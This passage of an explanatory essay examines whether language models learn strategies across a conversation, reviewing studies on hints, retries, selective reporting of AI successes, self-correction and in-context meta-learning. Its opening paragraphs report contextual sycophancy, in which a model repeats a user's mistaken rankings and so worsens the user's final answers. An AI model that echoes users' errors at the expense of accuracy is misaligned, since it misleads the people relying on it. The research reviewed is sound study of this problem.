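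Participants whose first ranking was closer to the experts' got better advice from the model. For each additional item in a first ranking that wasn't on the experts' list, the model's recommendations contained 0.26 more such items on average. Participants' final rankings were also less accurate when the advice repeated more of their mistakes. Koyuturk and colleagues call this contextual sycophancy. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, but they add that the repetition may instead occur because models tend to reuse whatever is prominent in their context.

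These are correlations, and people who rank items badly may also ask less useful questions. But the researchers also ran an experiment in which one group watched a video about writing clear prompts and the other watched one about avoiding sycophancy. The second video didn't reduce the share of mistakes that the model repeated, but it did cut the odds that the model would put a wrong item at the same rank as the participant had to about a quarter of what they would otherwise have been.

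Worryingly for the mathematician, a user's good ideas can pass into the model's replies in the same way as mistakes. An expert who leans towards the right approach will find the model favours it too, and may take this as a sign of insight. The same model may seem much less insightful to a beginner who leans towards a wrong approach.

### Using a hint takes ability

A defender of the model can reply that it still has to turn a hint like "try small cases" into a proof, which many models can't do. Mahdavi and colleagues found that their reasoning model often ignored the hints they inserted. It would end its reasoning immediately, or start the next paragraph with "Wait" or "But" and return to its own plan. They rewrote the hints in the model's style and blocked such words for the next 200 tokens. Even so, on 370 of the 2,500 problems, the model ignored or contradicted every hint, including the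 ones that carried out the missing step, and never reached an acceptable solution.

Other results support this. On household tasks with two objects, advice did not help the small model that Zhang and colleagues trained, which succeeded 10% of the time with advice and 13.3% without it. Claude solved only three of the nine gravity problems with the general recipe, and in several cases it hardly used the algebra program.

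The reply is correct, so a success after a hint is evidence about the model. In the example with eight approaches, the user's three bits would help little if the model could finish the proof only 5% of the time. The 80% success rate reflects the model's ability, and giving two models the same hint would be a fair way to compare them.

Strategy learning would raise the model's one-in-eight chance of choosing the right approach. If the model has learned from the first five problems how to tell which approaches suit which problems, it should choose better on the sixth without a hint. Narrowing the eight approaches down to two would raise its chance of success from 10% to 40%. But if the user named the right approach on each of the first five problems, the model would probably solve about four of them whether or not it had learned to choose, so that record can't show whether its chance on the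 sixth is still 10%.

A model can also get better at using one particular person's hints, much as the horse Clever Hans became very good at reading his questioners' unintended cues. In a conversation, the model's results would then improve steadily as long as the same user kept helping, but would improve little or not at all on problems it worked on alone.

Two of the training experiments show how much a model's performance with help can differ from its performance without it, although both changed the model's weights as well as its context. When Liu and colleagues gave their student model full credit for answers it got right only after guidance, its success with guidance rose faster at first, but its final accuracy without guidance was 70.6%, compared with 76.2% when such answers received less credit. Zhang and colleagues found that a model trained with advice in every prompt later solved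 86.0% of household tasks without advice. The figure was 93.9% when the model had also practised regularly without advice during training, and 86.7% when it had never received any.

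## Retries, filtering and selective reporting

A user can get better results from a model without giving it a single hint, simply by asking again. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and that chance never changes. All n attempts fail with probability 0.9ⁿ, so

P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

The share of problems solved is 10% with one attempt, 41% with five and 65% with ten. Suppose a user gives up after one attempt in the morning, allows five after lunch, and allows ten by the evening because the model has begun to seem promising. The share solved then rises from 10% to 65% in a day only because the user allowed more attempts.

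The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the user can recognise a right answer. Both assumptions are doubtful in a real conversation.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Suppose the user accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, 10 are right, and the user accepts 9 of them. The other 90 are wrong, and the user accepts 9 of those too. Half of the accepted answers are therefore right, compared with 10% of the raw ones. In terms of odds,

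odds that an accepted answer is right = (1/9) × (0.9/0.1) = 1,

where 1/9 is the odds before anyone judges the answer and the second factor measures how well the user tells right from wrong. If the user gets better at this during the day and accepts only 5% of wrong answers, two thirds of the accepted answers will be right. A mathematician who has spent hours reading one model's proofs probably does get better at it.

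More attempts don't raise that share. With up to ten attempts per problem and a judge who accepts 10% of wrong answers, the user accepts an answer on 86% of problems. Half of those answers are wrong, so the true success rate is 43%, compared with 65% for a perfect judge. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed that wrong answers which pass the check limit accuracy, no matter how much computing is used for further attempts. In their programming experiments, the best number of attempts was often below ten, because with more attempts the harm from accepting wrong programs outweighed the benefit of finding right ones.

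### Choosing, abandoning, stopping and publishing

The most familiar kind of filtering is choosing among attempts. In February 2026 OpenAI tried an unreleased model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level mathematics problems. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) discloses that some of the published proofs were "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment". That judgment was fallible: OpenAI first thought its proof for problem 2 was probably right and later decided it was wrong. OpenAI was also still training the model between attempts, so part of the improvement over those days came from changed weights. It estimated that at least five of the ten proofs were likely to be correct, but nobody can calculate a success rate per attempt without knowing how many attempts there were.

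Users also abandon conversations that are going badly. Suppose half of a user's conversations happen to open in a way that gives the model a 35% chance of solving each problem, and the other half in a way that gives it a 5% chance. The model solves 20% of first problems overall. If the user continues only the conversations where it solved the first problem, it solves 31% of second problems. The rate rises because the user dropped nearly all of the bad conversations, even though the model's chance of success stayed the same within each conversation.

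Stopping at success affects the record more subtly, by guaranteeing that it ends well. Three failures followed by a success can look like learning even if the fourth attempt was merely lucky and the user stopped there. The mathematician, too, might have gone on to a problem 6 if problem 5 had gone wrong.

Publishing only successes selects which users' results readers see. Suppose 100 mathematicians each give the same five problems to a model that always has a 60% chance of solving each one. On average, three or four of them will see two failures followed by three successes (0.4² × 0.6³ = 3.5%), and they are the ones likely to report that the model improved.

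In a 2026 lecture quoted in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao complained, "Successes are announced and failures are not." Adamczewski and Bloom call the announced solutions a numerator without a denominator. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported success rates of 1% to 2% in a database of AI attempts, including failures, at questions posed by Paul Erdős. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which a model screened 700 Erdős conjectures listed as open and human experts evaluated its findings. The experts classed 13 as addressed, but eight of those already had solutions in the literature.

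Adamczewski and Bloom's remedy is to fix the problems and the budget in advance. They gave five models the same 68 open Erdős problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved 3% of them and the other four models resolved none. The scores are low partly because Bloom chose problems for their difficulty and interest, and because the models had to write each proof in a form that a computer could check. But the percentages count every problem attempted, and the models worked without human guidance.

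### After a bad run

The mathematician suggested small cases just after the model had failed twice. People usually step in after a bad run, which is often partly bad luck. Because of regression to the mean, the next results tend to be better whether or not anyone steps in.

If a model has a 60% chance of solving each problem and gets advice after failing two in a row, it will solve 60% of the next three on average even if the advice does nothing. The advice will seem to have raised its success rate from zero to 60%. Advice that lowered the model's chance to 50% would still seem to have raised the rate from zero to 50%.

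*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, answered 100 questions that require combining several facts and got 64 wrong, so its accuracy on those 64 was zero by selection. The researchers then allowed up to four more attempts. The model solved 13 of the 64 when it wrote reflections on its failures and read them before trying again, and 14 when it retried with no memory of having failed. Anyone who ran only the version with reflections might have concluded that the model had learned from its mistakes on 13 questions.

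The failures that prompted the advice are therefore a poor baseline. The mathematician would get a fairer one by giving a memoryless copy of the AI problems 1 and 2 several times each.

### Ten attempts, with and without feedback

*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, by Bartłomiej Cupiał and colleagues, reports a much larger comparison of this kind, using thirteen open-weight models with 1 to 120 billion parameters. A student model attempted a problem, and a program checked the answer. If the answer was wrong, a teacher model commented on it and the student tried again, for up to ten attempts. The problems covered olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH), competitive programming (Codeforces), language puzzles (Linguini) and puzzles about coloured grids (ARC-AGI1). Every model served as both student and teacher, which made 169 pairs for each problem set.

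In the condition without feedback, the student received a fixed request to revise its solution. The table gives the average percentage-point gain from the first attempt to the tenth. The average-teacher column covers all thirteen teachers, including the student itself.

| Problems | Retry without feedback | Student's own feedback | Average teacher | Best teacher for each student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
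| Omni-MATH | 20.7 | 24.7 | 28.3 | 36.9 |
| Codeforces | 17.8 | 23.8 | 27.2 | 35.1 |
| Linguini | 7.6 | 9.1 | 10.7 | 17.6 |
| ARC-AGI1 | 11.6 | 17.1 | 17.8 | 23.1 |

Retrying without feedback produced roughly half of the gain that students made with their best teacher. Students' own feedback added only a little on average, but the effect varied widely. On Omni-MATH, one Qwen model gained 53.1 points with its own feedback and 24.6 without, but six of the thirteen students gained less with their own feedback than by retrying without any.

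The grid puzzles are poor evidence for the value of feedback, because scores differed between conditions before any student had received feedback. Students in the retry condition solved 6.6% of the puzzles on the first attempt, compared with about 10% in the other conditions. One model, Gemma 4 31B, accounts for nearly all of the gap. It began at 10.5% in the retry condition and at 53.3% in the condition with its own feedback, so something other than feedback must have differed between those runs.

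The last column of the table is also filtered, because Cupiał and colleagues picked each student's best teacher by the same final scores they reported. This gave lucky teachers an advantage. If all thirteen teachers were equally good, the best of thirteen scores on Omni-MATH's 512 problems might beat the average by up to about four points through luck. The actual difference was 8.6 points, and Gemma 4 26B was the best teacher for ten of the thirteen students, which is unlikely to be luck. So some teachers were better, but the average-teacher column is a safer guide to how much feedback adds. By that measure, feedback adds 7.6 points on Omni-MATH, less than half the 16.2 points measured with the best teachers.

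Most of the improvement came early. The second attempt alone brought 31% to 58% of the total gain, depending on the problems, and the first five attempts brought 71% to 87%. Plain retrying gives the same pattern, even if the model learns nothing between attempts. Suppose a model can't solve half of the problems and has a 50% chance of solving each of the others on every attempt. It will solve 25% of the problems on the first attempt, 37.5% by the second and almost 50% by the tenth, so the second attempt brings about half of the gain.

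The student's identity explained 80% to 96% of the variation in gain between student-teacher pairs, and the teacher's only 1% to 13%. First-attempt scores poorly predicted which students would gain most. With their best teachers, GPT-OSS-120B went from 54.7% to 69.7% on Omni-MATH, while Gemma 4 31B went from 41.8% to 72.9%. For a given student, the best and worst teachers still differed by an average of 15.8 points. These figures may understate how much a human specialist could help, because every teacher was a model following the same instructions, usually without access to the answer.

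In all of these conditions, a perfectly accurate checking program ended each run at the first right answer, so no student could spoil a correct solution by revising it. Even students in the retry condition received some feedback, because the message asked for "a corrected solution", which implied that the last one was wrong. The 20.7-point gain on Omni-MATH therefore came from retrying with reliable verdicts, which a mathematician working on an open problem can't always provide.

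### Trying again from scratch

Those students could also see their previous attempt, which can make a retry worse. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave small programming models four kinds of retry: a fresh start, a bare notice of failure, the actual test results, and the test results plus the model's own reflections. The test results did not measurably improve on the bare notice, which served as a placebo. A fresh start worked best for the models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights and tied for best at 7 billion. Models that could see their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% after a fresh start.

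Bai and colleagues gave three newer models up to six attempts at computer tasks in their main experiments. Compared with memoryless retries, written reflections raised GPT-5.4 nano's success rate on a simulated shopping site from 39% to 55%, but lowered GLM-4.7-FlashX's from 50% to 46%.

Feedback that names the defect is more useful. *DecompGym* (2026) tests whether models can design algorithms that break large optimisation problems into parts. After 119 failed first attempts, a retry that used the judge's reasons solved 94 problems, while a fresh attempt solved 67. The difference was largest when the judge had rejected the method, often because the program claimed an optimal result without proving it. With the reasons in its context, the model's next attempt passed that check in 42 of 44 cases, compared with 40 of 101 without them. In most of the remaining failures, the model had been told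 only that the result missed its target. The retries that used reasons also included the previous program, which may explain part of the improvement.

Fresh attempts alone solved more than half of those problems, so a success after "try again" in the mathematician's transcript is weak evidence of learning.

### Being told that an answer is wrong

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of the early reported gains from self-correction depended on an answer key, which experimenters had used to stop the model once it was right. GPT-3.5's score on school mathematics problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with the key, but fell to 74.7% after two rounds of self-review without it. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the score rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the key and fell to 41.8% without it, because the model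 kept changing right answers.

As in the example with eight approaches, being told only that an answer is wrong helps most when few answers are left. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) tested a Llama model with 8 billion weights whose only feedback was being told when it was wrong. On science questions with four options, one correction method raised its score from 21% to 61%, while taking the most common of ten independent answers gave 31%. On competition mathematics, where the answer could be any of hundreds of numbers, the same feedback raised the score from 9% to 20%, while taking the most common answer gave 21% without any feedback. Much of the gain on the science questions probably came from eliminating wrong options.

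GPT-3.5 is obsolete, and newer models that reason at length before answering do better, though not always. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) asked five models to reconsider their answers to four-option mathematics questions. For four of them, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the revised answers were statistically no better than answers generated from scratch, and for the fifth they were slightly worse. Human participants improved from 83% to 88% under the same rules.

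In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 difficult tasks and scored each answer against a checklist. Over five rounds of revision without guidance, GPT-5 went from 27.5% to 29.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 29.5% to 31.3%. When the researchers named the checklist items that an answer had missed, the two models reached 79.0% and 94.7%. Those items were also the grading criteria, so naming them revealed much of what the answer had to contain. But the difference suggests that these models could make most fixes and mainly had trouble finding what to fix.

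Self-correction looks more effective on problems whose answers are easy to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested models on finding true-or-false settings that satisfy a logical formula, which are hard to find but simple to verify. After one review without outside feedback on correctness, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and it didn't change any right answers to wrong ones. Replacing every answer with a new sample would have left average accuracy at about 75.6%, so the model must have done something better than resampling. Gains were smaller on general reasoning and expert-knowledge questions, where some models changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

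Developers have also trained models to judge harder work. The model in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) writes a proof, grades it, and revises it until it gives the proof full marks or has made eight attempts. Its proofs of olympiad-level problems improved substantially as the researchers allowed more attempts, and the proofs it graded highest were better than its average proof. A model like this can turn a failed proof into a correct one without anyone giving it hints or choosing among its attempts. If that happened in the mathematician's transcript, the model would deserve credit for the proof, but the improvement would not be evidence of strategy learning, because the model could already check and revise its proofs at turn 1.

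## In-context meta-learning in language models

In-context meta-learning occurs when earlier tasks in a conversation make a model faster or better at learning later ones. If a(n, t) is the model's chance of success on try t at task n, then in-context learning is a rise in a(n, t) with t, as the model uses feedback on one task. With in-context meta-learning, this rise gets steeper as n grows.

Suppose a model succeeds 50% of the time on its first try at task 1 and 52% of the time on its second, after one piece of feedback. If it then collects facts that are useful for later tasks, it might start task 10 at 90% and move to 92%. If it instead gets better at learning, it might start task 10 at 50% again and reach 90% on the second try. Its results improve a lot in both cases, but only in the second does it get more out of the feedback.

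Real learning curves are harder to read because a model that starts with a high score has little room to improve. A model that starts at 90% can gain at most ten points, so its curve will look flat even if it has become an excellent learner.

The mathematician's record contains almost no evidence of this kind. The model solved problems 3 and 5 on its first reply, so there were no corrections on them from which to measure how quickly it learned. The evidence would be better if the model had needed six corrections on problem 1, four on problem 2 and one on problem 5, provided the problems were equally hard and the corrections equally informative.

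### Harlow's monkeys

In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow measured learning to learn with a task in which a monkey chooses between two unfamiliar objects, one of which has food under it. The food stays under the same object for a fixed number of trials, and then two new objects replace the pair. The monkey can only guess on the first trial with a new pair, however many pairs it has seen before, but if it learns from that guess, it can choose correctly on the second trial every time.

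Harlow's monkeys worked through 344 such problems. *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) reports that they chose correctly on 52% of second trials in the first 8 problems and on over 90% in the last 112. Harlow called this the formation of a learning set, which he defined as "learning how to learn efficiently in the situations the animal frequently encounters" (quoted in Thomas, 2012, *Learning set formation and conceptualization*).

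A monkey can reach that level by following a simple rule: stay with an object that had food, and switch if it didn't. The rule works for any pair and contains no information about which object has the food. *Structure learning in action* distinguishes these two kinds of knowledge. The monkeys learned the task's structure, that one object has food and the other doesn't, so they could quickly learn which object had the food in each new pair.

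Medin rejects two simpler explanations for the monkeys' improvement. They weren't reusing one solution, because the problems had none in common, and they weren't just getting used to the apparatus, because they had already practised moving objects for food. But he doubts that they learned anything very abstract. He argues that monkeys come to expect rewards, and that what they learn from those expectations carries over between problems with similar features. A steep curve shows that a learner has improved at learning, but not what it has learned.

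The variety of the practice problems mattered too. In one experiment that Medin reviews, monkeys practised for 2,000 trials on six pairs of objects and then did about as well on new pairs as monkeys with no practice. In another, four objects were enough, but the experimenter combined them in every possible way, so each object was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The mathematician's five problems all concerned families of sets, so they resemble the six pairs more than Harlow's 344 pairs.

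When researchers unintentionally repeated 90 problems after a month, young monkeys did better than chance on the first trial. This and other later experiments suggested that Harlow was wrong to guess that his experienced monkeys would do little better than chance on the first trial of an old problem. A learner can remember facts and use a strategy at the same time, and only tests with new objects can tell the two apart.

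### GPT-3 and the slot machines

*Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to report this effect in a language model. It tested a version of GPT-3 on sequences of five small tasks, keeping all the earlier tasks in the context.

In the regression version, the prompt described five machines that turn an input x into an output y. Each machine followed its own straight line,

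y = ax + b + noise,

with a usually near −2 and b near −100. GPT-3 predicted y for one input, saw the true value, and went on to the next, for five inputs per machine. The researchers chose falling lines because GPT-3 tended to expect rising ones.

GPT-3's squared error fell within each task and was also lower in later tasks. Each additional task reduced the error a little less than half as much as each additional data point. The researchers also measured GPT-3's expectations before each task by having it predict a whole line without any data. It first predicted rising lines with positive values. After two tasks it predicted falling lines with negative values, and after three its predicted intercept had moved towards −100.

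The evidence that GPT-3's expectations changed is convincing, but the statistics don't establish that it learned faster in later tasks. Coda-Forno and colleagues estimated separate effects for position within a task and task number. This analysis can detect lower error in later tasks, but detecting faster learning would require a term for the interaction between the two. GPT-3 may have learned mainly where the tasks' lines usually lie, which would improve its first guess on each task.

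The other task gets closer to a change in strategy. GPT-3 made ten choices between two slot machines in each of five imaginary casinos. It saw only the payout of the machine it chose, so it had to learn from its own decisions. Its losses compared with always playing the better machine fell from casino to casino. After four casinos it did as well as a simple program that always plays whichever machine looks best so far. The improvement across casinos was statistically clear but small, with a coefficient about a seventh of the one for practice within a casino.

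Before the first casino, GPT-3 predicted that a machine would give 545 points on average. By the end, its average prediction was 6.5, much closer to the true average of zero. When choosing a machine in later casinos, it also relied more on the difference between the two machines' rewards so far, and it became slightly more likely to try the machine it had less information about.

Corrected expectations could explain part of that change. A player who expects 545 points from an untried machine has good reason to leave one that just gave 4. Once the player expects about 6, staying makes more sense, even if the rule for choosing hasn't changed. The casino prompt also stated that one machine in each pair was always better, which is close to what Harlow's monkeys had to discover.

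In these experiments, a program drew the tasks at random and reported the true values or payouts regardless of what GPT-3 had answered, so the improvement can't have come from a user who saw the model fail and gave it a useful hint. The researchers did choose to put similar tasks in a row, however, and the effect was larger when a task resembled the earlier ones.

On 42 real-world datasets, earlier tasks helped GPT-3 mostly by improving its first guess, apparently because it had learned the range in which answers could fall. On multiple-choice questions about science and mathematics, examples from other subjects helped most when the prompt held none from the same subject, raising accuracy by 22 points to 55%. These examples may have done little more than show GPT-3 how to answer, as in de Wynter's maze task.

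The effect also varied between models. MPT-30B showed it on the falling lines, but smaller versions of GPT-3 and the Falcon and Llama 2 models didn't. Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest that training on longer contexts may help, but call this speculative. In the paper's first version, they also found the effect in GPT-4, although it did slightly worse than GPT-3 on the real-world data. Earlier tasks can also hurt performance. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) treats interference between tasks in one prompt as a counterpart of forgetting during training, and Rød and colleagues measured such interference in their small models.

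### Ten games with a hidden pattern

*LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) introduces seven text games to test whether models detect what a series of tasks has in common. In the number-guessing game, the model plays ten rounds. In each round it must find a whole number between 1 and 1,000, and after every guess a program reports whether the target is higher or lower. The program draws all ten targets from a small hidden set, such as {137, 793}.

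A sensible player starts with binary search, guessing 500 and then halving the remaining range each time. This takes about nine guesses on average. After a few games, the player should notice that the same targets repeat and try those first. With two targets, this takes 1.5 guesses on average.

The researchers varied how much the prompt gave away.

| Prompt | What it adds in number guessing |
|---|---|
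| No information | Nothing beyond the rules and the fact that there are ten games |
| Vague hint | The numbers might follow a pattern, so earlier games are worth attention |
| Full information | All targets come from a set of three specific numbers, which the model still has to identify |

They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found three kinds of failure.

When given no information, the models often ignored the shared structure and started from scratch, even though all the earlier targets were in their context. In one series, the hidden set was {592, 781, 926}, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still opened game 9 with binary search. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved similarly.

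Models given a vague hint looked for a pattern more often but used it unreliably. In one version of the game, the stated range was 365 to 10,365, but every target lay between 1,400 and 2,400. Before game 10, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that the previous nine targets had ranged from 1,461 to 2,278. It then wrote that it would continue with binary search, guessed 5,365, and needed twelve more turns.

Full information sometimes made results worse because models over-applied the pattern. In a word game, they proposed words that the rules didn't allow. In a game where the best slot machine alternated between two positions, they committed to one. Mittal and colleagues think following the stated pattern became a goal that competed with winning.

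A model that neglects a pattern nobody mentioned is easy to judge too harshly. The prompt gives a range of 1 to 1,000, and the researchers concede that a well-instructed model shouldn't invent hidden assumptions. Using the pattern also adds fairly little to the reward. A game solved in t guesses earns 1 − 0.02t, so binary search earns about 0.82 and knowing the two possible targets earns 0.97. But the prompt includes an instruction to use as few guesses as possible, and using the pattern would cut the average from about nine to 1.5.

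These failures matter for the mathematician because a user routinely supplies what the no-information prompt leaves out. "Doesn't this look like problem 2?" is a vague hint in Mittal and colleagues' sense, and "all of these yield to small cases" is close to full information. If the model restarts from scratch on each problem until the user says something like this, it was the user who noticed the connection between the problems.

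Number guessing is also a lenient test in one respect, since a model that guesses 137 because it was a previous answer is only reusing that answer, which is less demanding than using a strategy. The results identify failures that could occur in a long conversation, but they are a poor guide to how often current models fail, because all three companies have since released stronger ones.

### Training on whole sequences

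Developers can train models to learn across tasks, an idea older than today's language models. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) adapted Harlow's task for a neural network that chose between images. After training the network on many series of trials, the researchers froze its weights and tested it on new images.

Mittal and colleagues did something similar with Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Their method, Cross-Task RL, uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Ordinary training rewards the model for each game separately. Cross-Task RL rewards it for the whole series of ten,

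R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₀,

where rᵢ is the reward in game i. A guess that costs a little in game 1 can now be worth making if it reveals something useful for the other nine.

The table gives the total reward over ten games and, in brackets, the change from the first game to the last.

| Game | Trained on series | Trained on single games | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 5.78 (+75%) | 3.36 (−11%) | 2.23 (−18%) |
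| Mastermind | 7.13 (+3%) | 5.12 (−18%) | 4.32 (−4%) |
| Hangman | 6.48 (+5%) | 5.53 (−5%) | 3.47 (−3%) |
| Word ladder | 9.20 (+1%) | 8.80 (−2%) | 5.35 (−5%) |
| Secretary (choosing the best of 20 candidates) | 7.60 (+24%) | 7.07 (+3%) | 4.58 (+15%) |
| Wordle | 6.23 (+11%) | 3.26 (−61%) | 2.54 (+8%) |

Models trained on series had the highest total in every game, and only they improved from the start of a series to the end in all six. But three of those improvements are 5% or less, and the totals combine two different benefits. Judging by the figures, the model trained on single games started ahead in Wordle, at about 0.62 against 0.55, then fell to 0.24 by game 10. Its training never included contexts full of earlier games, which probably explains much of that fall. Part of the benefit of training on series was therefore that it kept earlier games from hurting performance.

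The number-guessing result also looks less impressive when compared with a player that remembers nothing from earlier games. Perfect binary search never takes more than 14 guesses, even over 10,000 numbers, so it would earn at least 7.2 in ten games. The model trained on series earned 5.78, so it still played each game rather badly even though it had learned to use earlier ones.

The benefits carried over to new patterns and, more weakly, to new games. On hidden patterns kept out of training, models trained on series of games beat the untrained model by an average of 55% and the models trained on single games by 26%. The researchers then trained on three games and tested on a fourth. Total reward was 14% higher than the untrained model's on average, but on number guessing the trained model still did worse in its last game than in its first. The researchers didn't include a model trained on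 single games here, so the 14% could partly reflect better game-playing in general.

Models can also learn to depend on help they receive in training, which matters when they work with users. Some models received the right answer after every training game, while others were told only whether they had succeeded. Those trained with the answers lost about half a point of total reward when they no longer received them, while the others maintained their performance. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that including advice in every prompt taught their small model to depend on it.

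Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a related objective in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. Their model had three attempts at each task and earned a reward for each success. They trained it on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, then tested it on two tasks it hadn't trained on, mazes and the code-breaking game Mastermind. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B succeeded on its third attempt.

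| Test | Untrained | Trained on single attempts | Trained on three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 22% | 45% | 55% |
| Mastermind | 27% | 21% | 59% |

The Mastermind result is more persuasive because ordinary training on the same games didn't help at all. In the mazes, the model trained on three attempts also explored more after a failure. It visited 4.7 new positions on its second attempt, compared with 1.6 for the untrained model, although ordinary training accounted for most of that increase. A larger version with 14 billion weights matched GPT-5.2, a much stronger OpenAI model. But Lin and colleagues reported the best of several saved copies of the larger version, chosen by third-attempt success on these two test games, so the result probably overstates its performance a little.

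The three attempts were at the same maze or the same code, so a model could succeed through in-context learning about that one task, for example by remembering which corridors were dead ends. The meta-learning happened earlier, when training changed the model's weights. The prompt also included a statement that the task would stay the same and an instruction to use information from earlier attempts, which again is the sort of thing a user says.

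### When to look for a different kind of rule

In the number games, a good player has to decide when to stop searching and start looking for a pattern. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, worked out when such a change is worthwhile. Their learner sees positions from 1 to 16, each labelled 0 or 1, and assumes a threshold rule, in which every position from some point upwards is labelled 1. Suppose two observations at position 15 are labelled 0. They could be noise, since the program flips 8% of labels, or position 15 could be a lone exception, or the real rule could be an interval that ends at 14, a kind of rule the learner isn't yet considering.

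The learner can pay a price c to start considering intervals. Let p be the probability that it needs them, Δ the loss per round from doing without them when it does, and δ the loss per round from considering them when it doesn't. With H rounds left, paying now is better than never paying if

H [pΔ − (1 − p)δ] > c.

With p = 0.7, Δ = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and c = 4, the bracket comes to 0.32, so the learner would gain 3.2 from the richer kind of rule with 10 rounds left and 9.6 with 30 left. Only the second gain exceeds c, so the learner should adopt the richer rule only in that case, even though the evidence is the same in both. In Li and colleagues' full solution, the richer kind of rule usually becomes the likelier explanation long before adopting it is worthwhile. A model may therefore be right to keep using an old method on the last problem of the day.

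Small models trained from scratch in this environment learned to weigh the price and the remaining rounds almost perfectly, but existing language models with 7 or 8 billion weights didn't. Their predictions had moved towards the labels that an interval would give at between 53% and 65% of the points where paying was best, yet ten of the thirteen models never paid at any of those points. The predictions had shifted as expected if the models had only moved the threshold, so the models were reacting to the failures without finding the rule behind them.

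The researchers then wrote the expected gain per round into the prompt. Most models became more willing to pay as the gain rose, but ignored the price and the number of rounds left. Three models that could reason at length before answering weighed all of these sensibly. When the prompt didn't state the gain, only one of the three finished its reasoning, and it failed to estimate the gain from the observations. None of these were frontier models, but users often provide the missing estimate. For example, a user who says "It's worth finding a better method now, because we have three more of these to do" is estimating Δ and H in ordinary language.

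### Structure that a model has but can't use

Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the range of earlier targets but didn't use it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap when they studied models' internal representations in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They placed unrelated words on a grid and gave models the record of a random walk between neighbouring words. The models never saw the grid, but as the walk went on, their internal representations of the words came to match its layout, with neighbouring words close together.

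The researchers then gave examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two steps below it, and asked the models to apply the rule to a new word. Four models from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families mostly did poorly, scoring about 40% on the smaller grid. Some scored above 75% when the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, so understanding the rule wasn't the main difficulty. Putting solved examples of the whole exercise at the start of the prompt, which is close to a direct test of in-context meta-learning, didn't fix the poor performance.

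GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which reason in writing before they answer, had some success when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids, though newer models may well do better. When the prompt included the coordinates, Gemini 2.5 applied the rule almost perfectly. A mathematician who writes "so these cases form a grid" after twenty turns gives the model a similar description, and its next answers may improve even if it could never have written that sentence itself.

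## Sequences of problems compared with a memoryless copy

A model's results can improve over a series of problems simply because the later problems are easier. Running a memoryless copy on the same problems controls for this, because easier problems improve the copy's results just as much.

Suppose two models each work through five problems that get steadily easier. The table shows each model's chances of success with the earlier problems in its context ("with history") and the chances of its memoryless copy.

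| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Problem 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, with history | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| Strong model, memoryless copy | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| Weaker model, with history | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| Weaker model, memoryless copy | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 30% |

The strong model has the higher average, and its curve rises by 40 points. But it does no better than its memoryless copy on any problem, so it learned nothing useful from the series. If the problems came in reverse order, its curve would fall by 40 points even though it had forgotten nothing. The weaker model did learn, and by problem 5 it is 40 points ahead of its copy.

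Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measure gain in the same way, as the reward with history minus the reward without it, where the reward r is whatever score the test gives. Averaged over the five problems, the gain is 20 points for the weaker model and zero for the strong one. To compare tests that use different scales and leave different amounts of room to improve, they also divide the average gain by the headroom, which is the distance between the copy's average and the highest possible score:

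normalised gain = (r̄(with history) − r̄(without history)) / (r_max − r̄(without history)).

The weaker model gained 20 of a possible 70 points, so its normalised gain is 29%. The physicist Richard Hake used a similar ratio in 1998 to compare physics courses by their students' test scores.

### Seven problems in a row

*EvaLearn* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 648 problems of six types, including summarising, mathematics and logic puzzles, arranged in 182 sequences of seven. Before each new problem, a model received the earlier problems, its solutions, and feedback from a judging model that followed a human-written rubric for each problem.

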